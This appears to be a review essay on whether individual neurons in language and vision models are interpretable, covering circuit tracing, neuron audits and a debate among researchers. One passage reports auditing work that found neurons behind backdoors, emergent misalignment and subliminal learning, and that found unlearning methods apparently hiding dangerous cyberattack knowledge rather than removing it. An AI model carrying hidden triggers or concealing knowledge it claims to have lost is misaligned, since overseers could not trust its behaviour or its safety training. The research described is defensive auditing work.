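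So far, the researchers have had difficulty scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones, and they suggest using them to study small examples of mechanisms that larger models may share.

### Mixture-of-experts toy models

Mixture-of-experts models achieve sparsity with less computation, because each token uses only a few of the model's subnetworks, called experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) asked whether this sparsity reduces superposition. They adapted the first network from *Toy Models of Superposition* by adding a router that sends each input to one or more small experts.

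One experiment compared a dense model that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions with mixture-of-experts models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model represented the most features per dimension. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts increased, and the mixture-of-experts models tended to stay near one.

Part of that trend may come from the measure. Chaudhari and colleagues averaged features per dimension over the experts, weighted by how much the router used each one, and then divided by the number of experts active at once. They describe the weights as renormalized shares, which add up to 1. If so, the weighted average needs no further division, and dividing it lowers the score to half in the model with 10 experts, which used two at a time, and to a fifth in the model with 20, which used five. The model with four experts used one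 at a time, so its comparison with the dense model is unaffected.

The mixture-of-experts models had less superposition than the dense model, but they reconstructed their inputs less accurately at every level of feature sparsity. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The abstract's suggestion that such models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance" is therefore too strong for these experiments.

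The result also describes how features overlap, not how individual neurons respond. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature monosemantic if it overlaps little with others, and they state that they did not try to align features with neurons. As in the original toy model, the hidden layer's coordinates are arbitrary. Even by this definition, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically in a larger test with ordinary random starting weights.

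*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that probes using a single neuron often did nearly as well as larger probes in mixture-of-experts language models, but performed poorly in dense ones. Some of this advantage may come from the router, which sorts tokens among the experts before their neurons process them.

### The repaired InceptionV1

Cammarata's result is the most relevant of these to depth, because the last layer of InceptionV1 was the best-known example of an uninterpretable late layer. Cammarata argues that architectural problems made the later layers "overflow".

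In the essay's summary, Cammarata describes the improvements only as ordinary changes meant to help deep layers learn. Batch normalization and skip connections both serve this purpose and came after InceptionV1, so they are natural candidates. If batch normalization was one of the changes, either it had the opposite effect from in AlexNet or something else outweighed its effect. Knowing which change mattered would help show whether the result should apply to other networks.

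The summary's standard for readability is that a neuron be "easily interpretable". 高 connects the 99 percent figure with the newer feature visualizations and attributes it to modern architectures such as ConvNeXt instead of the repaired InceptionV1. Both networks may have reached that figure, but 高 mentions no independent raters for either.

The rise from almost none to 99–100 percent reflects changes in both the network and the tools, since the early estimate used the old versions of both. 高 reports that the newer tools alone made the original InceptionV1 considerably more readable. But Cammarata retrained the original architecture and found that its deep layers were still messy, which suggests that architecture matters too. Measuring the share of neurons in this retrained network that pass the new standard would show how much each change contributed.

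If the architecture explains most of the original network's decline in readability, that decline was not a general effect of depth. The repaired network has the same size and learns from the same photographs, yet its last layer is readable. A shortage of neurons should affect both versions equally, so it cannot explain the difference unless the repair also changed which features the last layer has to represent. That is possible, because earlier layers that learn better might leave less work for the last one, and the term "overflow" suggests layers with too much to represent. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed depth trend than against superposition. It also does not directly apply to language models, where the clearest cases of mixing are in early layers.

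A blinded comparison by independent raters is still needed, like the one suggested earlier for ConvNeXt and the original InceptionV1. It could start with the original architecture and add the changes one at a time, with several training runs for each version. A small sample should be enough if the reported figures are right, because about one in 20 last-layer neurons from the original network would pass the old standard, compared with nearly all 20 from the repaired one. Cammarata has put the repaired network online to browse, so others could begin by rating its neurons.

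## Causal tests of neurons in current large models

In 2026, several teams tested neurons in current language models by examining which later neurons they drive, which words they promote and what the model gets wrong without them. Neurons look easier to interpret in these tests than they did in surveys of smaller models. A few hundred neurons can account for a particular behavior, most neurons have one main function when they fire strongly, and a neuron seldom adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. The evidence is weaker for weak activations, early layers and the largest models. Critics also doubt that interpretable neurons bring researchers much closer to explaining what a model does.

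### Tracing a behavior to its neurons

A circuit is the part of a network that produces a particular behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder versions of the task, other words come between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each version, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

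They ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to the right choice. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference changes with that activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and each unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.2, its estimated contribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

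A gradient describes only small changes, so it can mislead in a strongly nonlinear network. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences. Arora and colleagues found better circuits with RelP, which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for a given sentence. For example, if a gated neuron has a gate value of 3 and a linear value of −4, Swish multiplies the gate value by 0.95, so the activation is 0.95 × 3 × (−4), or −11.4. With the 0.95 held fixed, multiplying the gate value and the linear value by their gradients assigns −11.4 to each. The total is twice the activation, so RelP halves both, and the contributions then add up correctly from layer to layer.

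To test a circuit, the researchers returned to the original model, left the chosen neurons alone and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then computed

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb, and m_none is that difference when every neuron is fixed. If the difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron fixed and 3.8 with only the circuit active, faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or 0.94. A second test, completeness, fixes only the circuit's neurons and applies the same formula. A result near 0 means the rest of the model cannot do the task without them.

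About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so these are at most 200 distinct neurons, or about 0.04 percent of the model's 458,752. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were about equally small and faithful. However, an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations imperfectly, so its circuits may need an extra node for the error, which nobody can interpret. Neuron circuits don't need this node.

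The 200 neurons could not produce the sentence by themselves. Fixing the other neurons at their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the prediction that a verb comes next, so the circuit contains only what distinguishes singular from plural. The same neurons may also belong to other circuits when the model processes different text, so a small circuit does not show that its neurons are monosemantic.

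Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, or about 100 per neuron, to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent. Someone who understood every neuron in this circuit would still have to explain those connections.

### Why activations give smaller circuits than outputs

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than autoencoder features, partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP block's output instead of the activations inside it. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. They attribute the difference to the activations having a privileged basis, which the outputs lack.

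Suppose a single neuron encodes that the subject is plural. A circuit of activations needs only that neuron. But the neuron adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, which spreads its effect over all the output coordinates. If each coordinate contributes equally, a circuit that keeps 100 of them preserves only 2.4 percent of the effect. Some of the evidence against neurons therefore came from coordinates that there was no reason to expect to be meaningful, as in the BERT study of the interpretability illusion.

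Arora and colleagues also suggest that newer architectures favor sparsity. Gated neurons may let a model hold more features without making more neurons active, and mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly. The suggestion about gating still needs to be tested, since gating made single neurons less clean in the small transformers that Smithline and Mascioli trained on modular addition.

### From Dallas to Austin

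Questions that require an unstated intermediate step are a harder case than the subject of a sentence, which leaves an obvious trace in the text. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced these steps in another model using transcoders, which are trained substitutes for MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps among the original neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

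Their method selected 257 neurons for this question. They manually picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched those in the earlier study.

| Group | Neurons | Layers, numbered from 0 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Promote a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
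| Promote "Austin" | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The order fits the one Elhage and colleagues had proposed, in which early neurons process the meaning of input words and late neurons help determine the output words. The researchers then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "State". For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

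One neuron in layer 23 has an automatically generated description about the word "is" in sentences on state capitals. Rescaling this neuron alone was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions about state capitals.

This is good evidence that single neurons can have specific and important functions, but not that typical neurons do. The 23 neurons are 9 percent of those selected, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. They had also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. Even among the chosen neurons, one that promotes "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

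Researchers have found small circuits for arithmetic as well as for grammar and geography. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work that identified small sets of neurons for arithmetic, including some that detect whether a number falls within a certain range.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Circuit studies select neurons that matter for a particular behavior, so they can't be used to estimate how common readable neurons are. Cammarata started from the neurons instead, in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots; about 7 percent have two related jobs; and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations.

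Africa (2026), summarizing the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* and acknowledging possible misreadings, treats the 2 to 4 percent as poles that looked like arbitrary mixtures. Some may be mixtures, while others may have one function that Cammarata did not recognize. Either way, their number would be large, since a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2 to 4 percent of these is 40,000 to 80,000.

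Counting poles also makes the result hard to compare with earlier surveys, because a high share of clean poles does not imply an equally high share of monosemantic neurons. Suppose every neuron in a layer detects a language with its positive pole and a sport with its negative pole. The layer scores 100 percent because each pole has one function, but every neuron responds to two unrelated things. Counting poles separately is still reasonable, because the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions and later layers can distinguish them.

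Cammarata acknowledges that the estimated percentage depends on where one stops counting weak activations. He prefers not to use one cut-off for all neurons because he thinks each neuron's own range of activations is informative. Without a fixed rule, other researchers cannot reproduce the percentage, though his approach may be sensible for studying a single neuron. He attaches little importance to the percentage and kept it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He also notes that it varies with depth, so an average over the model may hide differences between layers.

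Neurons seemed much harder to interpret in 2023. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Applying 2026 methods to that model, or to GPT-2 XL, would show how much of the improvement comes from better tools.

Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. This is the most important claim about the largest models, but also the one with the least published support. The essay left the details to a companion paper, but inneratom-ai points out that all the sparsity figures in that paper come from one model.

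### Sorting a neuron's firings by their circuits

Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. They tried to judge neurons by their computation rather than by whether their inputs look related. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and how later neurons used its output. They then grouped firings with similar circuits into what they call modes.

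Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their causal effect. The others had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important firings serve a small set of functions that a short description can cover.

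This approach can handle abstract properties better than a list of top examples does, because it puts two texts with nothing obvious in common into one mode if the network processes them in the same way. A neuron that detects such a property therefore need not look polysemantic. But the number of modes depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as one. If two firings share seven of their ten most important earlier neurons, they belong to the same mode under a cut-off of 60 percent and to different modes under one of 80 percent. The procedure judges neurons consistently, which helps when comparing layers, but researchers must still choose the cut-off.

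### Predicting when a neuron will fire

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one. In the detection test, one of several used to check the descriptions, another model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* can easily tell a passage about the ship from one about tax law. Passages about other shipwrecks would show whether the description is precise. The figure is also less impressive if the neuron fires rarely. Suppose it fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge then correctly flags 95 passages and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than one in 50 flagged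 passages activates the neuron.

In the simulation test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token where the neuron fires strongly. Replacing the missing activations with these predictions recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. This is a smaller share of the total damage. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this can be recovered, 73 percent of the restorable damage is 0.0058, or 58 percent of the total. The test is far more demanding than a correlation because the predictions have to work inside the network. GPT-4's explanations from 2023 had largely failed causal tests by other researchers.

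Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions merely happened to fit the top examples. But the test doesn't show whether a description is complete, because a neuron that responds to two topics could exceed its corpus maximum on text about either one.

### The problem of weak activations

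All these results are most reliable for strong activations, which is also where the older surveys were most likely to miss a second function. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, all at once, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that weak activations together carry little information the model needs, and it is a good reply to the criticism that the study neglects them.

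A small average increase in loss can include serious failures in rare cases, which may matter most to a safety researcher. If the loss was 2.0 before the ablation, it rose by 0.058, which makes the correct token about 6 percent less likely on a typical prediction. But the average would be the same if 99 percent of predictions were unaffected and the loss on the remaining 1 percent rose by 5.8, making the correct tokens in that 1 percent about 330 times less likely.

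The paper shows some sign that the damage was uneven. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those whose gate and linear values are both negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so these activations are usually weak, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations tends to discard them. If the model's reasoning relied on them, the rise in average loss understated the harm.

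The 92.2 percent figure also excludes the shared expert, which was not trimmed, and the dense models that inneratom-ai tested needed a larger share of their neurons. Weak activations may therefore matter more in other models than in this one.

### Many inputs, one output

A neuron can fire on unrelated texts and still have the same effect each time, like the neuron that promotes "John". Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream to study this possibility. They report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

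The architecture guarantees that a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, even if its weights are random. The result shows that this vector carries a single concept, which the architecture does not guarantee.

Superposition among neurons would make mixed output vectors common. Each of the three neurons that together identify "social security" also fires on some other phrase. If the model used both phrases, we would expect each neuron's vector to contribute to both, with later layers cancelling the unwanted part. Each firing would then add at least two unrelated concepts. A rate of 1 percent is therefore evidence against widespread sharing of this kind, at least for concepts that the researchers' method can detect.

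*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here show how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the model's later computation. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Applying the average to a neuron's output vector gives a list of the words the neuron promotes.

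The lens can miss or distort some outputs. For example, a neuron might mark two tokens as parts of one phrase without making any particular word more likely. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026), some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. Their improved lens groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It also includes a correction that other researchers developed to make the lens more faithful in early layers.

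That weakness makes questions about depth harder to answer. In Pythia, the clearest cases of mixed neurons were in early layers and involved word combinations. A lens that reads out words is least reliable there, and a neuron's effect may be hardest to name. A single figure of about 1 percent doesn't show whether the exceptions are concentrated in those layers. Because the figure counts cases, it also doesn't estimate the share of neurons that are polysemantic.

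Shone and Dunlap's one result about layers comes from moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare an early neuron with a late one. If a vector means about the same thing at layer 10 as at layer 20, researchers can use one set of labels for both.

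They also looked at facts, which had seemed to be spread over too many neurons to trace. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact. This is like the earlier example, where a neuron for France and another for capitals, each with a clear meaning, together produce "Paris".

### Neurons as detectors, steering vectors and auditing aids

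If neurons are readable, they should be useful without further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promote.

These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. Steering vectors are added to the residual stream to change a model's behavior, for example to make it more or less likely to refuse a request.

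We would expect this difference between the two results if neurons had cleaner outputs than inputs. A detector depends on what makes the neuron fire, so every unrelated text that activates it is a false alarm. Steering uses only the neuron's output vector, so what normally activates the neuron doesn't matter. But there are other possible explanations. For example, a trained classifier learns from labels and can combine many neurons, so it might do better even if each neuron were perfectly monosemantic.

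Auditors have also used neurons to find hidden behaviors in models that had undergone further training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such a model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models had backdoors, behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly more generally, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap found neurons responsible for the trained behaviors and built auditing methods that work from the weights. They conclude that further training reuses functions that neurons already had.

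They then applied the same approach to unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They examined public models trained to forget material on cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, using mechanisms similar to backdoors.

These practical advantages remain even if many neurons are mixed. An auditor only needs to find some neurons that track the behavior in question, which may be easier than explaining the whole model. J Bostock made a similar point in reply to Africa's summary of the essay, arguing that researchers could trace circuits in the original network without first training transcoders. This would save considerable compute on the largest models, where training a second model on every layer takes a lot of it.

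### The dispute over what readable neurons explain

Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly objected to the conclusions that readers might draw from it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two such objections. Chris Potts said the hard problems remain as hard as they were before the essay. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives outsiders a false impression of the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda thinks the essay's claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

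Potts had also called the essay little more than a hunch. That criticism was fairer in October than it is now. The essay was presented as a working hypothesis, and its main figure came from preliminary audits, but the November papers supply experiments that others can repeat. They do not answer Potts's point about the hard problems or Hilton's objection.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent probably measure different things, despite seeming to contradict each other. Cammarata counts poles with a recognizable function, whereas Hilton is talking about understanding how a model works. We can know that a neuron in layer 23 responds to "is" before the name of a capital without knowing how the model arrives at "Austin" or when it will make a mistake. The connections contain much of that information, and even the circuit for subject–verb agreement had about 100,000 of them.

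The problem grows with the number of neurons that a model needs on each token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 286,000. If 2 to 4 percent of them were as hard to understand as the hardest poles in Qwen3-32B, every prediction would involve between 5,700 and 11,400 neurons that nobody understood. Most of these might be unimportant, but an investigator would have to check.

Nanda's view that the essay leaves the general picture unchanged is consistent with his team's earlier change of direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from decomposing models completely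 to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include recent cases of unwanted behavior, whose investigation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Cleaner neurons could help with such investigations but do not remove the time pressure behind the shift.

Cammarata accepts part of the criticism and says that the good news has limits and is not a full solution. The open question about combinations of neurons is crucial here because, if a model's important decisions depend on patterns across thousands of neurons, those decisions could be hard to predict even when each neuron is perfectly readable.

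Another objection is that the techniques may not apply to architectures that the leading companies keep private. Arora and colleagues used Llama and Gemma models, Goodfire's detailed paper covers one Qwen model, and Shone and Dunlap used open models although they worked with Anthropic. testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can check this, but thinks it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to carry over. Less of it could carry over if models make greater use of recurrence, which runs the same layers repeatedly. A neuron in such a model would fire at several stages of processing and might have a different function at each, so its depth would no longer be a single number.
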